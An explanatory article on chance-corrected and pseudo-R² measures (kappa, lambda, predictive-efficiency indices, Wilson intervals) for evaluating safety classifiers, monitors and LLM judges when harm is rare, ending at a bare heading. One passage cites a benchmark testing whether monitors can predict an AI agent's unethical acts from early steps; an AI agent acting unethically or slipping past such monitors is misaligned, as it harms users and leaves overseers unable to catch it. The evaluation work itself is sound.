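# Chance-corrected and pseudo-R² measures for evaluating classifiers when harmful cases are rare

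## What is being measured, and why accuracy fails when harm is rare

Chance-corrected and pseudo-R² measures express how much better a classifier does than a guesser who knows nothing about the individual case. They matter most when one of the two answers is rare, as in medical screening, storm forecasting and the detection of harmful content, because a guesser can be right nearly all the time by always giving the common answer. Chance-corrected measures include Cohen's kappa and the Matthews correlation coefficient, and pseudo-R² measures include McFadden's R² and Nagelkerke's R².

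AI developers face this problem when testing their safety systems. A safety classifier sorts text, or the actions of an AI system, into harmful and harmless. A monitor does this for the inputs, outputs or actions of a deployed system. An LLM judge is a large language model that labels or scores the outputs of other models. All three are detectors, meaning systems that label or score a case as harmful. Developers use them to block messages or send them to human reviewers, and to count how often a new model misbehaves.

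To test a detector, evaluators collect cases, ask people to label each one harmful or harmless, and compare the detector's output with these reference labels. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to choose between LLM judges, calls such a collection a golden set. The basic measures treat the reference labels as the truth, even though expert raters can disagree. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the clinicians who rated chatbot replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

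### Flags, scores and preferences

The form of a detector's output limits which measures apply. The simplest form is a flag, a yes or no for each case. Many detectors also produce a score, ideally a probability, so that about 30% of the cases scored 0.30 are harmful. A threshold turns scores into flags, and choosing it means weighing missed harmful cases against false alarms. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons who operate extensively on everyone above 10% accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one.

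Scores and flags from the same product can give very different impressions. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial service that returns both a risk score and a recommended action, and counted a message as flagged when the service recommended acting on it. On English messages about gambling harm, every harmful case had a higher score than every harmless one, yet the flags missed 14.4% of the harmful cases. Some threshold on the score would have sorted that test set perfectly, so the misses came from the rule that turned scores into actions. (The messages were synthetic, and a software company, ImproveIT Solutions, commissioned the study.)

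For preference judgements, by contrast, people read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model, which developers use to train other models, scores each response separately, and its scores match people's choice when the response they picked scores higher. Neither answer is rare, since the preferred response can come first or second, and random guessing is right half the time. Collot and colleagues therefore consider plain accuracy suitable for pairs and object to it only for detectors that judge one response at a time.

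### The error table

For flags, everything starts from a table with four cells:

| | Reference label: harmful | Reference label: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | true positive (harm caught) | false positive (false alarm) |
| **Not flagged** | false negative (harm missed) | true negative (correctly left alone) |

Writing TP, FP, FN and TN for the four counts and N for their total, the basic rates are:

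- Base rate, or prevalence: the share of cases that are truly harmful, (TP + FN) / N.
- Recall: the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, TP / (TP + FN). Medical writers call it sensitivity.
- False-positive rate: the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, FP / (FP + TN). One minus this rate is the specificity.
- Precision: the share of flagged cases that are harmful, TP / (TP + FP).
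- Accuracy: the share of all cases on which the flag matches the label, (TP + TN) / N.

Recall and precision are easy to confuse because they have the same numerator, the number of harmful cases flagged. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, and nobody knows which cases are harmful while the detector is running. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, so it describes what a human reviewer finds in the queue. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, points out that recall, specificity and the base rate together determine every other ratio in the table.

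Suppose a service handles 100,000 conversations, of which 1,000 (1%) are harmful. Detector A has a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.02. Detector B flags fewer conversations, with a recall of 0.50 and a false-positive rate of 0.001. The silent detector never flags anything.

| | Detector A | Detector B | Silent detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm caught (TP) | 900 | 500 | 0 |
| Harm missed (FN) | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
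| False alarms (FP) | 1,980 | 99 | 0 |
| Correctly left alone (TN) | 97,020 | 98,901 | 99,000 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| False-positive rate | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Precision | 31.3% | 83.5% | undefined |
| Accuracy | 97.9% | 99.4% | 99.0% |

These numbers are invented, but A at least resembles a real product. The service Tuzhykov tested had a recall of 88.6% and a false-positive rate of 1.3% across six kinds of harm in English.

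The 1% base rate is high for a general chatbot. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts and 0.01% contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. At a base rate of 0.01%, a million messages would contain 100 harmful ones. Detector A would catch 90 of them and raise almost 20,000 false alarms, so its precision would be below 0.5%.

### What goes wrong with accuracy

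By accuracy, B ranks first, the silent detector second and A last, even though A catches the most harmful cases and the silent detector catches none.

The reason is that accuracy counts a missed harm and a false alarm as one error each. A makes 2,080 errors, of which 1,980 are false alarms. The silent detector makes 1,000, all of them misses. Starting from silence, each correct flag adds one right answer and each false alarm takes one away, so

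accuracy of a detector − accuracy of silence = (TP − FP) / N.

For A this is (900 − 1,980) / 100,000, or −1.08 percentage points, and for B it is +0.40. A detector is therefore more accurate than never flagging anything only if more than half of its flags are right. This is hard to achieve when harm is rare. At a 1% base rate there are 99 harmless cases for every harmful one, so even a detector that caught all the harm would be less accurate than never flagging if it flagged more than one in 99 harmless cases.

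Accuracy also changes with the mix of cases. Powers describes it as an average of recall and specificity weighted by prevalence:

accuracy = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × specificity.

At a 1% base rate, accuracy gives specificity 99 times the weight of recall. If half the conversations were harmful, the weights would be equal, and accuracy would be 94% for A, 75% for B and 50% for a detector that never flags anything. A becomes more accurate than B once the base rate passes about 4.5%, although neither detector has changed. Precision also depends on the base rate. In Tuzhykov's tests, precision for the social engineering category was 95.7% on a test set that was about half harmful. He estimated that it would be 8.3% at a 1% base rate, using the pessimistic ends of the error margins.

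A is not necessarily the better detector. Moving from B to A catches 400 more harmful conversations but adds 1,881 false alarms, nearly five for each extra catch. That may be worthwhile if a false alarm takes a reviewer half a minute to check, but may not be if it locks someone out of an account. The problem with accuracy is that it weights missed harmful conversations and false alarms equally, without anyone having chosen that weighting.

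Real evaluations come out much like the invented one. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, studied an LLM judge that looks for suicidal thoughts and self-injury in conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. In a blinded review of 600 randomly drawn conversations, clinicians found six such cases. The judge had flagged all six, along with five others, so it was right on 595 of 600. A judge that never flagged anything would have been right on 594. Two more false alarms would have put the working judge behind. (Six cases are very few, and the 95% interval for the judge's recall runs from 54.1% to 100%. Some of the researchers also work for the company that makes Ash.)

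Collot and colleagues compared two judges on 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which violated a safety policy. One judge had a recall of 0.76 and an accuracy of 0.85, and the other had a recall of 0.57 and an accuracy of 0.90. The researchers use the case to show that accuracy favours the judge with the lower recall. Labelling every response safe would have given an accuracy of 0.917, higher than either judge's.

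*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports a similar reversal when detectors reason before they answer. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, so a team that looked only at accuracy would have switched it on. But when the threshold allowed false alarms on at most 1% of harmless cases, one safety classifier had a recall of 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

Accuracy means little without the base rate, but researchers still report it alone as evidence that their LLM judges are reliable. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) reports 86.8% accuracy for an LLM that labelled a companion chatbot's replies as harmful or non-harmful, or 217 correct labels on 250 human-annotated dialogue pairs. If 33 of the 250 replies were harmful, labelling every reply harmless would have achieved the same accuracy, whereas if half were harmful, 86.8% would be a respectable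 result.

### The log-likelihood of a yes/no outcome

A flag is either right or wrong, but a probability can be wrong by degrees, and the log-likelihood measures how wrong it is. For a single case, the log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the true outcome. If the model assigned harm a probability *p*, this is ln *p* when the case is harmful and ln(1 − *p*) when it is harmless. The highest possible value is zero, which occurs when the true outcome was assigned a probability of 1, and the value falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. The log-likelihood of a whole set is the sum over its cases.

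In an example set of 100 conversations, one is harmful. A reasonably good model gives the harmful conversation a 0.60 probability of being harmful and each harmless one 0.02. A second model, which statisticians call the null model, uses only the base rate and gives every conversation 0.01.

| | The harmful case | The 99 harmless cases | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed model | ln 0.60 = −0.51 | 99 × ln 0.98 = −2.00 | −2.51 |
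| Null model | ln 0.01 = −4.61 | 99 × ln 0.99 = −0.99 | −5.60 |

The null model does slightly better on the harmless cases but so much worse on the harmful one that its total is lower. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so if the cases are independent, the informed model gave a probability of about 8% to the exact pattern of outcomes that occurred, and the null model about 0.4%. For the 100,000 conversations of the running example, the null model's log-likelihood is about −5,600, a thousand times larger in magnitude.

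Accuracy does not distinguish the null model from the silent detector. With a threshold of 0.5, the null model also flags nothing and is right 99% of the time. Log-likelihood would distinguish them if silence meant assigning harm a probability of zero, because a single harmful case would then make the silent detector's log-likelihood minus infinity.

Machine-learning engineers call the same quantity, with its sign reversed, log loss or cross-entropy, and often use it to train models. Van Calster and colleagues class it as strictly proper, which means that the correct probabilities score better on average than any others. It requires probabilities, which a classifier that only flags cases does not provide.

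### Two families of remedy

The first remedy is more than a century old. In 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published tornado forecasts that were correct 96.6% of the time. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how, within two months, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Finley had predicted 100 tornadoes, was right about 28, and missed 23 others. By the rule above, his accuracy had to be lower than that of never forecasting a tornado, because he had 72 false alarms and only 28 hits.

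Gilbert estimated how many tornado forecasts would have come true by luck and subtracted them. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed another correction that November. He imagined that some fraction of the forecasts came from an infallible method and the rest from a random one, and he used the infallible fraction as the measure of success. Finley's table scores 0.216 on Gilbert's measure and 0.523 on Peirce's. Both men corrected for luck in the same 2,803 forecasts, but they made different assumptions about what results luck would have produced.

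Many chance-corrected measures, Cohen's kappa among them, share one form:

(observed result − result expected by chance) / (best possible result − result expected by chance).

A score of zero means the classifier does no better than chance, and a score of one means it is perfect. The measures differ in what they count as the result and in their chance baseline, the rule used to represent an uninformed guesser. They need only the four cells of the error table, so they suit detectors that return flags.

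The second remedy uses the model's predicted probabilities. It compares the model's log-likelihood with the null model's (−2.51 against −5.60 in the small example) to measure how much information about each case improves the predictions. Pseudo-R² measures put that improvement on a scale where the null model scores zero, by analogy with the share of variance explained in linear regression.

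## Drawing the labelled sample and restoring the real base rate

The error table for detectors A and B covered all 100,000 conversations, as if somebody had labelled every one. In practice, evaluators can label only a few hundred or a few thousand, so they have to choose which ones, and the choice affects some measures much more than others.

The simplest design is a random sample, in which every conversation has the same chance of selection. The sample then has roughly the same base rate as the traffic, so the evaluator can compute recall, precision and accuracy directly from it. But nearly all the labelling effort goes on harmless conversations. At a 1% base rate, 3,000 labels yield about 30 harmful cases (chance could easily make it 20 or 40), and the evaluator has to estimate recall from those cases alone.

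### What 30 harmful cases can show

Suppose detector A catches 27 of the 30. Its estimated recall is 0.90, but a different 3,000 conversations would have given a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty: over many repeated samples, about 95% of such intervals contain the true value. For a share, a good choice is the interval that the statistician Edwin B. Wilson published in 1927:

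(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.90 and n = 30, the interval is (0.964 ± 0.125) / 1.128, or roughly 0.74 to 0.97, so Detector A might miss anywhere from about 3% to 26% of harmful cases.

The more familiar formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0.79 to 1.01 for the same data, although recall cannot exceed 1. It does worse when a detector makes no errors. For 30 catches out of 30, its interval has zero width, which implies that recall is certainly perfect, while Wilson's interval runs from 0.89 to 1.

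With 500 harmful cases and the same 90% caught, the Wilson interval narrows to 0.87–0.92, but a random sample would need about 50,000 labels to include that many harmful cases. The false-positive rate takes far fewer labels to estimate. The original 3,000 labels include about 2,970 harmless conversations, and if A flags 59 of those, the interval for its false-positive rate is about 1.5% to 2.6%.

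### Enriching the sample and weighting it back

Evaluators build enriched samples to get more harmful cases for the same money. They collect harmful cases from user reports, past incidents or targeted searches, or write their own, and add harmless ones. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Polish safety classifiers trained and tested on 6,885 texts, deliberately balanced so that about 45% were harmful or potentially unsafe.

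Recall and the false-positive rate survive enrichment, because each looks at only one class. Precision and accuracy mix the two classes, so the evaluator has to restore the real proportions by giving each case a weight:

weight = the class's share of deployment traffic / the class's share of the sample.

For a sample of 500 harmful and 500 harmless conversations and a real base rate of 1%, each harmful case gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 and each harmless case 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. Detector A's results then look like this:

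| | Cases in the sample | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 450 | 0.02 | 9.0 |
| Harmful, not flagged | 50 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Harmless, flagged | 10 | 1.98 | 19.8 |
| Harmless, not flagged | 490 | 1.98 | 970.2 |

Without weights, A's precision is 450 / 460, or 97.8%. With them it is 9 / 28.8, or 31.3%, the figure that the full 100,000 conversations gave. Accuracy goes from 94% to 97.9%. (A logistic regression fitted to an enriched sample needs a related correction, to its intercept.)

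*Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026), a paper on choosing training data for forecasts of rare events, defines the weight as the number of cases in the population divided by the number in the sample. Here the weights are 2 and 198, which are a hundred times those above and give the same precision.

Weighting cannot add information that the sample lacks. Detector B flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, so among 500 harmless cases it will typically flag none or one. If it flags none, its weighted precision is 100%. If it flags one, the weighted counts are 5 correct flags and 1.98 false alarms, and precision falls to 72%. The true figure is 83.5%, which this sample could not have produced. A sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases is therefore poorly suited to measuring precision when harm is rare. It is sensible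 to estimate the false-positive rate and the base rate from a random sample, which is nearly all harmless anyway, and to use the enriched sample to measure recall.

The weights also correct only the proportion of harmful to harmless cases, so the harmful cases in the sample must still resemble those in deployment, and so must the harmless ones. Tuzhykov's tests of a commercial text-safety service show how much recall can depend on the mix of harmful cases. Across all languages, the service caught 95.1% of perpetrators' messages but only 63.6% of third-party reports of ongoing harm, though he sent the reports without the settings that the service offers for them. Such reports made up 9% of his harmful cases. On a platform where harmful cases were half reports and half perpetrators' messages, recall would be about 79%. The false positive rate also varied with the type of harmless message. The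 service flagged 10 of 171 harmless messages that differed only slightly from harmful ones, and none of the 99 unrelated everyday messages.

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) report a more extreme case in *Baszta*. Their classifier, built as a rival to the Bielik Guard classifiers, flagged 5.5% of the safe texts in one test set and, with the same settings, 85.5% of the "neutral" posts in another. The neutral posts were full of profanity and insults, but moderators at the Polish social media site they came from had let them stand. Weighting only the two classes can't correct for this difference, though weighting each type of case can partly do so if the evaluator knows how common each type is in deployment.

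Tuning thresholds on an enriched set with no harmless cases can produce many false alarms. Górski and colleagues initially tuned theirs on a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts, 97% of which concerned crime. Because the benchmark included no safe text, false alarms were not penalised, and the tuning lowered the crime threshold to 0.025. At that setting, the classifier flagged every safe text as crime.

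### Harmful cases that the detector itself found

Harmful cases are easy to collect from conversations a detector has already flagged, but a test set built from them cannot measure what that detector misses. If reviewers check all 2,880 of A's flags, they find 900 harmful conversations. A test set made from those 900 gives A a recall of 1.00 because it leaves out the 100 harmful conversations A missed. The set can also understate B's recall. If the 500 harmful conversations B catches include the 100 that A missed, B's measured recall is 400 / 900, or 44%, when its true recall is 50%. Using cases found by an older version of A, or by a keyword filter that misses similar conversations, introduces a milder version of the same bias.

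*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by drawing separate samples for precision and recall. Bluesky is a social network that publishes the labels its moderators and automated tools attach to posts. To measure precision, the researchers took 1,000 posts with a harm label and judged 83.7% of them harmful. To measure recall, they took 1,000 random posts from the whole stream and found 27 harmful ones. Bluesky had labelled 6 of these, a recall of 0.222 with a Wilson interval of about 0.11 to 0.41. An audit of labelled posts alone would have missed the larger failing, which was the harmful posts left unlabelled. The 6 labelled posts were among 10 with kinds of harm that Bluesky mostly labels automatically, such as sexual images. Bluesky had labelled none of the other 17, which moderators usually see only when somebody reports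 them.

The precision figure needs its own weights because the researchers drew about 111 posts for each of nine labels, although "porn" made up 71% of those labels in the 2025 data and "rude" made up 2%. All the sampled "porn" labels were correct, compared with 50.9% of the "rude" ones. The unweighted precision of 83.7% describes performance across kinds of harm. Weighting each label's precision by how often Bluesky applied that label raises the overall figure to about 95%, which describes the typical label.

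Singh and colleagues also searched for misses directly. They took 336 labelled images and looked up the most similar unlabelled post for each. A reconstruction of Bluesky's automated rules flagged 47 of these posts, and reviewers judged 36 of the other 289 unsafe. In 22 of the 36, the image classifier had detected a relevant feature but scored it below the threshold. This kind of search helps diagnose failures, but it does not yield an estimate of recall because the probability of finding each missed post is unknown.

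Known chances are what make a detector's own scores safe to use in sampling. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, set out the conditions. The evaluator may pick some cases more often than others, as long as every case has a known, non-zero chance of selection and the weights undo the difference. In the running example, reviewers could label all 2,880 of A's flags, each with a weight of 1, and a random 3,000 of the 97,120 unflagged conversations, each with a weight of 32.4. They would expect to find about three harmful cases among the unflagged ones, and three would give

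estimated recall = 900 / (900 + 3 × 32.4) = 0.90.

The estimated count of missed harmful cases is unbiased but imprecise. Finding one harmful case in the unflagged sample would put estimated recall at 0.97, while finding six would put it at 0.82. If the reviewers had skipped the unflagged conversations, no weighting could have accounted for the missed harm, because those conversations would have had zero chance of selection.

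Sampling more heavily from the unflagged cases with higher scores can make the estimate less variable, provided the scores are informative. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports using this approach on notes from meetings with firms, where few of the notes concern wages. The researchers sorted the paragraphs into ten bands, sampled from each and weighted the results. Their recall estimates centred on 0.951, close to the full-data value of 0.950, with a spread of 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling.

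Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested several sampling designs for estimating a classifier's error rate. On a model that misread about 1% of handwritten digits, with 100 labels, combining score-based sampling with fixed bands cut the estimate's mean squared error about ninefold compared with random sampling. On a small breast-cancer dataset, sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores predicted the errors poorly. Adding the bands made it better than random sampling.

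### Precision at an assumed base rate

An evaluator who has recall and the false-positive rate can work out precision for any base rate without weighting individual cases:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate).

For detector A at a 1% base rate, this is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0198), or 31.3%. Across three base rates the two detectors compare as follows:

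| Base rate | Precision of A | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 31.3% | 83.5% |
| 0.1% | 4.3% | 33.4% |

The same formula is easier to reason about in odds. The odds that a flag is right equal the odds that a case is harmful, multiplied by the ratio of recall to false-positive rate. That ratio is 45 for A and 500 for B. At a 0.1% base rate, the odds of harm are 1 to 999, so the odds that one of A's flags is right are 45 to 999.

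*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searches police crash reports for pregnancies, which have about that base rate. To keep false positives from swamping the true cases, the researchers first run a text search and correct their count for classifier errors only among the hits. Of those hits, 78.2% are genuine. The researchers separately estimate the share of cases the search misses.

The precision estimate depends on the assumed base rate. If 30 of 3,000 randomly sampled and labelled cases are harmful, the estimated base rate is 1%, with a Wilson interval of 0.7% to 1.4%. Over that range, A's precision runs from 24% to 39%, even if its recall and false-positive rate are known exactly.

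Sometimes evaluators have to borrow a base rate from another setting. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can predict an AI agent's unethical act from its early, innocent-looking steps. The paper computes precision at a base rate of 8%, the approximate share of malicious requests among real user queries, and acknowledges that the rate at which agents misbehave is a different quantity. In its example, a detector with 90% recall and 90% specificity has 44% precision at an 8% base rate. The formula gives only 8% precision for the same detector if one case in a hundred is harmful.

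The benchmark's results show a trade-off between misses and false alarms. The researchers set what they call a lenient standard, which requires a model to miss at most 25% of unethical trajectories with a precision of at least 70%. None of the seven models in their main comparison met it. Gemma3-27B missed only 13.9%, but its precision was 34.9%. GPT-5.4 had 100% precision but missed 30.8%.

A precision of 100% deserves some suspicion. It means the test produced no false alarms, in which case the formula gives 100% at every base rate. But a monitor could produce no false alarms on 1,000 harmless cases and still have a false-positive rate of almost 0.4%. At that rate, a monitor with GPT-5.4's recall would have a precision of about 65% if 1% of trajectories were unethical.

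Tuzhykov handles this by putting the lower Wilson limit for recall and the upper limit for the false-positive rate into the formula. In three of his six categories of harm, the service flagged none of the 115 to 118 harmless English messages, so the observed precision was 100%. The upper limit for the false-positive rate was still 3.2%. The bound on precision in these categories was therefore about 20% at a 1% base rate, 56% at 5% and 73% at 10%. In the other three categories, where there were some false alarms, the observed rates put precision at 18–36% when 1% of messages are harmful. These are cautious figures for ordinary traffic, because he had language models write most of the harmless messages to resemble harmful ones. (The vendor had engaged the company that commissioned the study, though it had no editorial control.)

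An evaluator can also work backwards to find how many harmless cases a test needs. With no false alarms among n harmless cases, the upper Wilson limit simplifies to 3.84 / (n + 3.84). Suppose recall is known to be 0.90 and the evaluator wants to be confident that at least half of all flags are right. The test then needs about 420 harmless cases with no false alarms at a 1% base rate, and about 4,260 at 0.1%.

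### A ranking that changes between benchmark and live traffic

The Polish classifiers show what can happen when evaluators compare detectors on differently drawn samples. Wróbel and colleagues tested theirs on real user prompts alongside several competitors, including HerBERT-PL-Guard, which is the same size. Górski and colleagues later tested some of the same systems on PolyGuard-PL, a public set in which 43.7% of prompts are harmful, and reported F1, which combines precision and recall.

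| | Precision on live prompts | F1 on PolyGuard-PL | False-positive rate on PolyGuard-PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard (0.1B) | 77.7% | 0.475 | 19.7% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 31.6% | 0.816 | 7.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (0.6B) | 11.4% | 0.766 | 8.5% |

Bielik Guard drops from first place to last. Górski and colleagues attribute the reversal to the base rate. Bielik Guard flagged 2.83% of the live prompts, so they infer that harm made up a few per cent of that traffic. A detector that flags many prompts does well where harm is common but raises too many false alarms where it is rare.

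That can explain why a ranking by F1 differs from a ranking by precision, but it cannot be the full explanation. In the odds formula, the base rate multiplies every detector's odds by the same amount, so a change in base rate alone cannot change which of two detectors has the higher precision. On PolyGuard-PL, the published figures imply a recall of about 75% for HerBERT-PL-Guard and 39% for Bielik Guard. The ratio of recall to false-positive rate is then about 11 for HerBERT-PL-Guard and 2 for Bielik Guard. If those rates had held on the live prompts, HerBERT-PL-Guard would have had the higher precision there too. But its false-positive rate on live prompts was 4.70%, against 0.63% for Bielik Guard.

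So the cases, or the definitions of harm, must have differed too. Wróbel and colleagues judged each system against its own list of harms, which makes their precision figures hard to compare. They also reported no recall on the live prompts. PolyGuard-PL is largely machine-translated, and its labels follow the categories that HerBERT-PL-Guard was trained to use. A platform choosing between these classifiers would need a random sample of its own traffic, labelled according to its own definition of harm.

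## Choosing the chance baseline for accuracy

Correcting accuracy for chance requires a figure for how often an uninformed guesser would have been right. The best possible accuracy is 1, so the general form of chance correction becomes

corrected accuracy = (observed accuracy − expected accuracy) / (1 − expected accuracy).

In *The Problem with Kappa*, Powers (2012) credits the formula to Jacob Cohen, who proposed it in 1960 for comparing human raters, and notes that it works with any definition of expected accuracy.

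### Four ways of guessing

Suppose a guesser flags a fraction *q* of conversations at random, without reading them. The guesser is right about a harmful conversation with probability *q* and about a harmless one with probability 1 − *q*, so

expected accuracy = base rate × *q* + (1 − base rate) × (1 − *q*).

At a 1% base rate, chance accuracy is 0.99 − 0.98*q*. The four usual baselines differ only in *q*. The last three columns give each detector's corrected accuracy.

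| Guesser | Share flagged (*q*) | Expected accuracy | Detector A | Detector B | Silent detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a fair coin | 50% | 50% | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Always names the commoner class | 0% | 99% | −1.08 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Flags at the base rate | 1% | 98.02% | −0.05 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Flags at the detector's own rate | 2.88% for A, 0.60% for B, 0% for silence | 96.18% for A, 98.41% for B, 99% for silence | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0 |

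A baseline that guesses by coin flip, by the more common class or by the base rate has the same expected accuracy for every detector on the same test set. Correcting for it rescales the scores but cannot change their order, so B still comes first, silence second and A last. Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno's *100% Classification Accuracy Considered Harmful* uses "accuracy paradox" for cases where the less accurate model has more predictive power, and subtracting a fixed baseline does not resolve that paradox. A ranks ahead of silence only when the baseline guesses at each detector's own flag rate.

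A fair coin is a sensible baseline when the two answers are equally common, as they are for preference pairs. Hochschule Rhein-Waal's *BCI Classification Performance Calculator*, a tool for research on brain–computer interfaces, sets chance at one divided by the number of classes, provided that every class has the same number of examples. Otherwise, always predicting the more common class scores above chance without any knowledge of the individual cases. Powers (2015), in *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation*, imagines predicting whether a student who guesses blindly will get each question of a multiple-choice exam right. With four options per question, predicting "wrong" every time is correct 75% of the time. Against a naive chance level of one in four, that prediction scores 0.67, and with a hundred options per question it would score 0.99.

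Textbooks call the second baseline the maximum chance criterion. It rightly gives a score of zero to a classifier that flags nothing, but it gives A a score of −1.08, because A makes 2,080 errors and the classifier that flags nothing makes 1,000.

The third baseline, the proportional chance criterion, is the sum of the squared class shares, here 0.01² + 0.99², or about 0.98. This is the expected accuracy of flagging 1% of conversations at random, which is less accurate than flagging none. In 100,000 conversations, 1,000 of them harmful, random flagging catches about 10 harmful cases but raises 990 false alarms, while flagging nothing misses all 1,000 and raises none. Measured against this baseline, a classifier that flags nothing therefore scores 0.49, about halfway between chance (0) and perfect accuracy (1), without using any information about the conversations.

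Schlottmann (1989), in *A BASIC program for classification analysis using proportional and maximum chance estimates*, gives an invented example in which a procedure beats the proportional chance baseline but not the maximum chance baseline. The procedure classifies 314 people, of whom 30 have an organic brain syndrome, 75 are psychiatric patients and 209 are normal, and gets 63.7% of them right. Proportional chance is 50.9%, so the corrected score is 0.26. Calling everyone normal would be right 66.6% of the time, and against that maximum chance baseline the corrected score is −0.09. Schlottmann repeats the advice to use the proportional criterion when the groups are nearly equal in size and the maximum criterion when they differ a lot. But the two baselines are nearly the same when the groups are nearly equal, so the advice amounts to using the maximum criterion whenever the choice matters.

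He also recommends looking at each group separately when one is especially important to find. The procedure found 20 of the 30 people with a brain syndrome, whereas guessing at the base rate would have found about three. That comparison somewhat overstates the procedure's advantage, because it diagnosed 69 people with the syndrome, and picking 69 people at random would have found between six and seven.

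The fourth baseline, used by Cohen's kappa, is a guesser who flags as many conversations as the detector does, but at random. Detector A flags 2,880 conversations. A guesser who flagged that many at random would catch about 29 harmful ones and make 3,822 errors in all. A makes 2,080 errors, which is 46% fewer. The drawback is that the baseline differs between detectors. A detector that flags more is compared with a guesser who makes more errors, so part of the difference between two detectors' scores can come from their baselines.

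Papers sometimes report a corrected score without saying which guesser it assumes. Powers turns the formula round to recover the answer:

expected accuracy = (observed accuracy − corrected accuracy) / (1 − corrected accuracy).

An accuracy of 97.92% and a corrected score of 0.456 imply an expected accuracy of 96.18%, so the baseline is A's own flag rate.

If half the cases are harmful, expected accuracy is 50% whatever the value of *q*, and all four baselines agree. On a balanced test set, A would score 0.88 and B 0.50 under any of them. This makes it easy to mix up figures from an enriched sample with figures from deployment. If an accuracy of 97.9% comes from traffic with a 1% base rate, its baseline has to come from that traffic too, rather than from a balanced sample, where the 50% baseline would make 97.9% look excellent.

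### Lambda and the indices of predictive efficiency

Social scientists arrived at similar measures by counting errors. Goodman and Kruskal (1954), in *Measures of Association for Cross Classifications*, wanted to express how strongly two sets of categories are related. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of Goodman (2024), they built an analogue of R², the share of variance explained in linear regression, by measuring how much knowing one variable reduces errors in predicting the other.

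Their best-known measure, lambda, compares two strategies for predicting the label. The first always predicts the more common label. The second checks whether the case was flagged and predicts the more common label in that group. For detector B, the second strategy cuts the errors from 1,000 to 599, so lambda is 0.40. For detector A, harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones even among the flagged cases (1,980 to 900). Both strategies therefore always predict "harmless", and lambda is exactly zero.

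Menard, in *Applied Logistic Regression Analysis*, takes the flags at face value instead and defines

predictive efficiency = (errors without the model − errors with the model) / errors without the model.

This is the general form written in terms of errors, and it is negative when the model does worse than the guesser. *Goodness-of-fit Tests for Logit Models Based on Probability Levels of Response Categories* (Pongsapukdee and Kumsri, 2006) gives the formulas for his three indices, which differ only in the number of errors expected without the model. Lambda-p uses the errors from always guessing the more common class (1,000 in the running example), tau-p those from guessing at the base rate (1,980), and phi-p those from guessing at the model's own flag rate (3,822 for A and 1,587 for B). The last three rows of the table of guessers show the values of the indices.

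Menard bases the choice on what the user could do without the model. Lambda-p suits situations where the user could treat everyone alike, which he illustrates with "lock 'em all up" and "let 'em all go". Tau-p assumes that the user cannot treat everyone alike and that the model should put as many cases in each class as belong there. Detector A violates the second assumption, since it flags 2,880 conversations when 1,000 are harmful. Phi-p suits selection, as when a company has to fill 20 posts from 200 applicants regardless of how many would do the job well.

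A review team with a fixed capacity is in the same position as the company. If reviewers can read 2,880 conversations, the realistic alternative to A's queue is 2,880 conversations drawn at random, which is the baseline phi-p uses. Lambda-p is the natural choice for a service that may go without a detector, although it still counts a missed harm and a false alarm as equally bad.

All of the indices depend on the base rate. Pongsapukdee and Kumsri simulated data with base rates from 5% to 50% and found that tau-p depended on it most with one type of predictor, and phi-p with another. Menard (2000) advises taking the base rate into account when choosing an index.

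According to a reply in Statalist's *Probit* (2006), a thread on a mailing list for users of the statistics package Stata, lambda-p is the same as the "Adj Count R2" that a Stata add-on prints. UCLA's *What are pseudo R-squareds?* gives an example with 200 cases, in which a model's accuracy is 0.810 and its adjusted count R² is 0.283. These figures imply that the more common outcome accounted for 147 cases. The model got 162 right, which is 15 more than always predicting that outcome would have, out of a possible 53 more.

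### The classification table and its cutoff of 0.5

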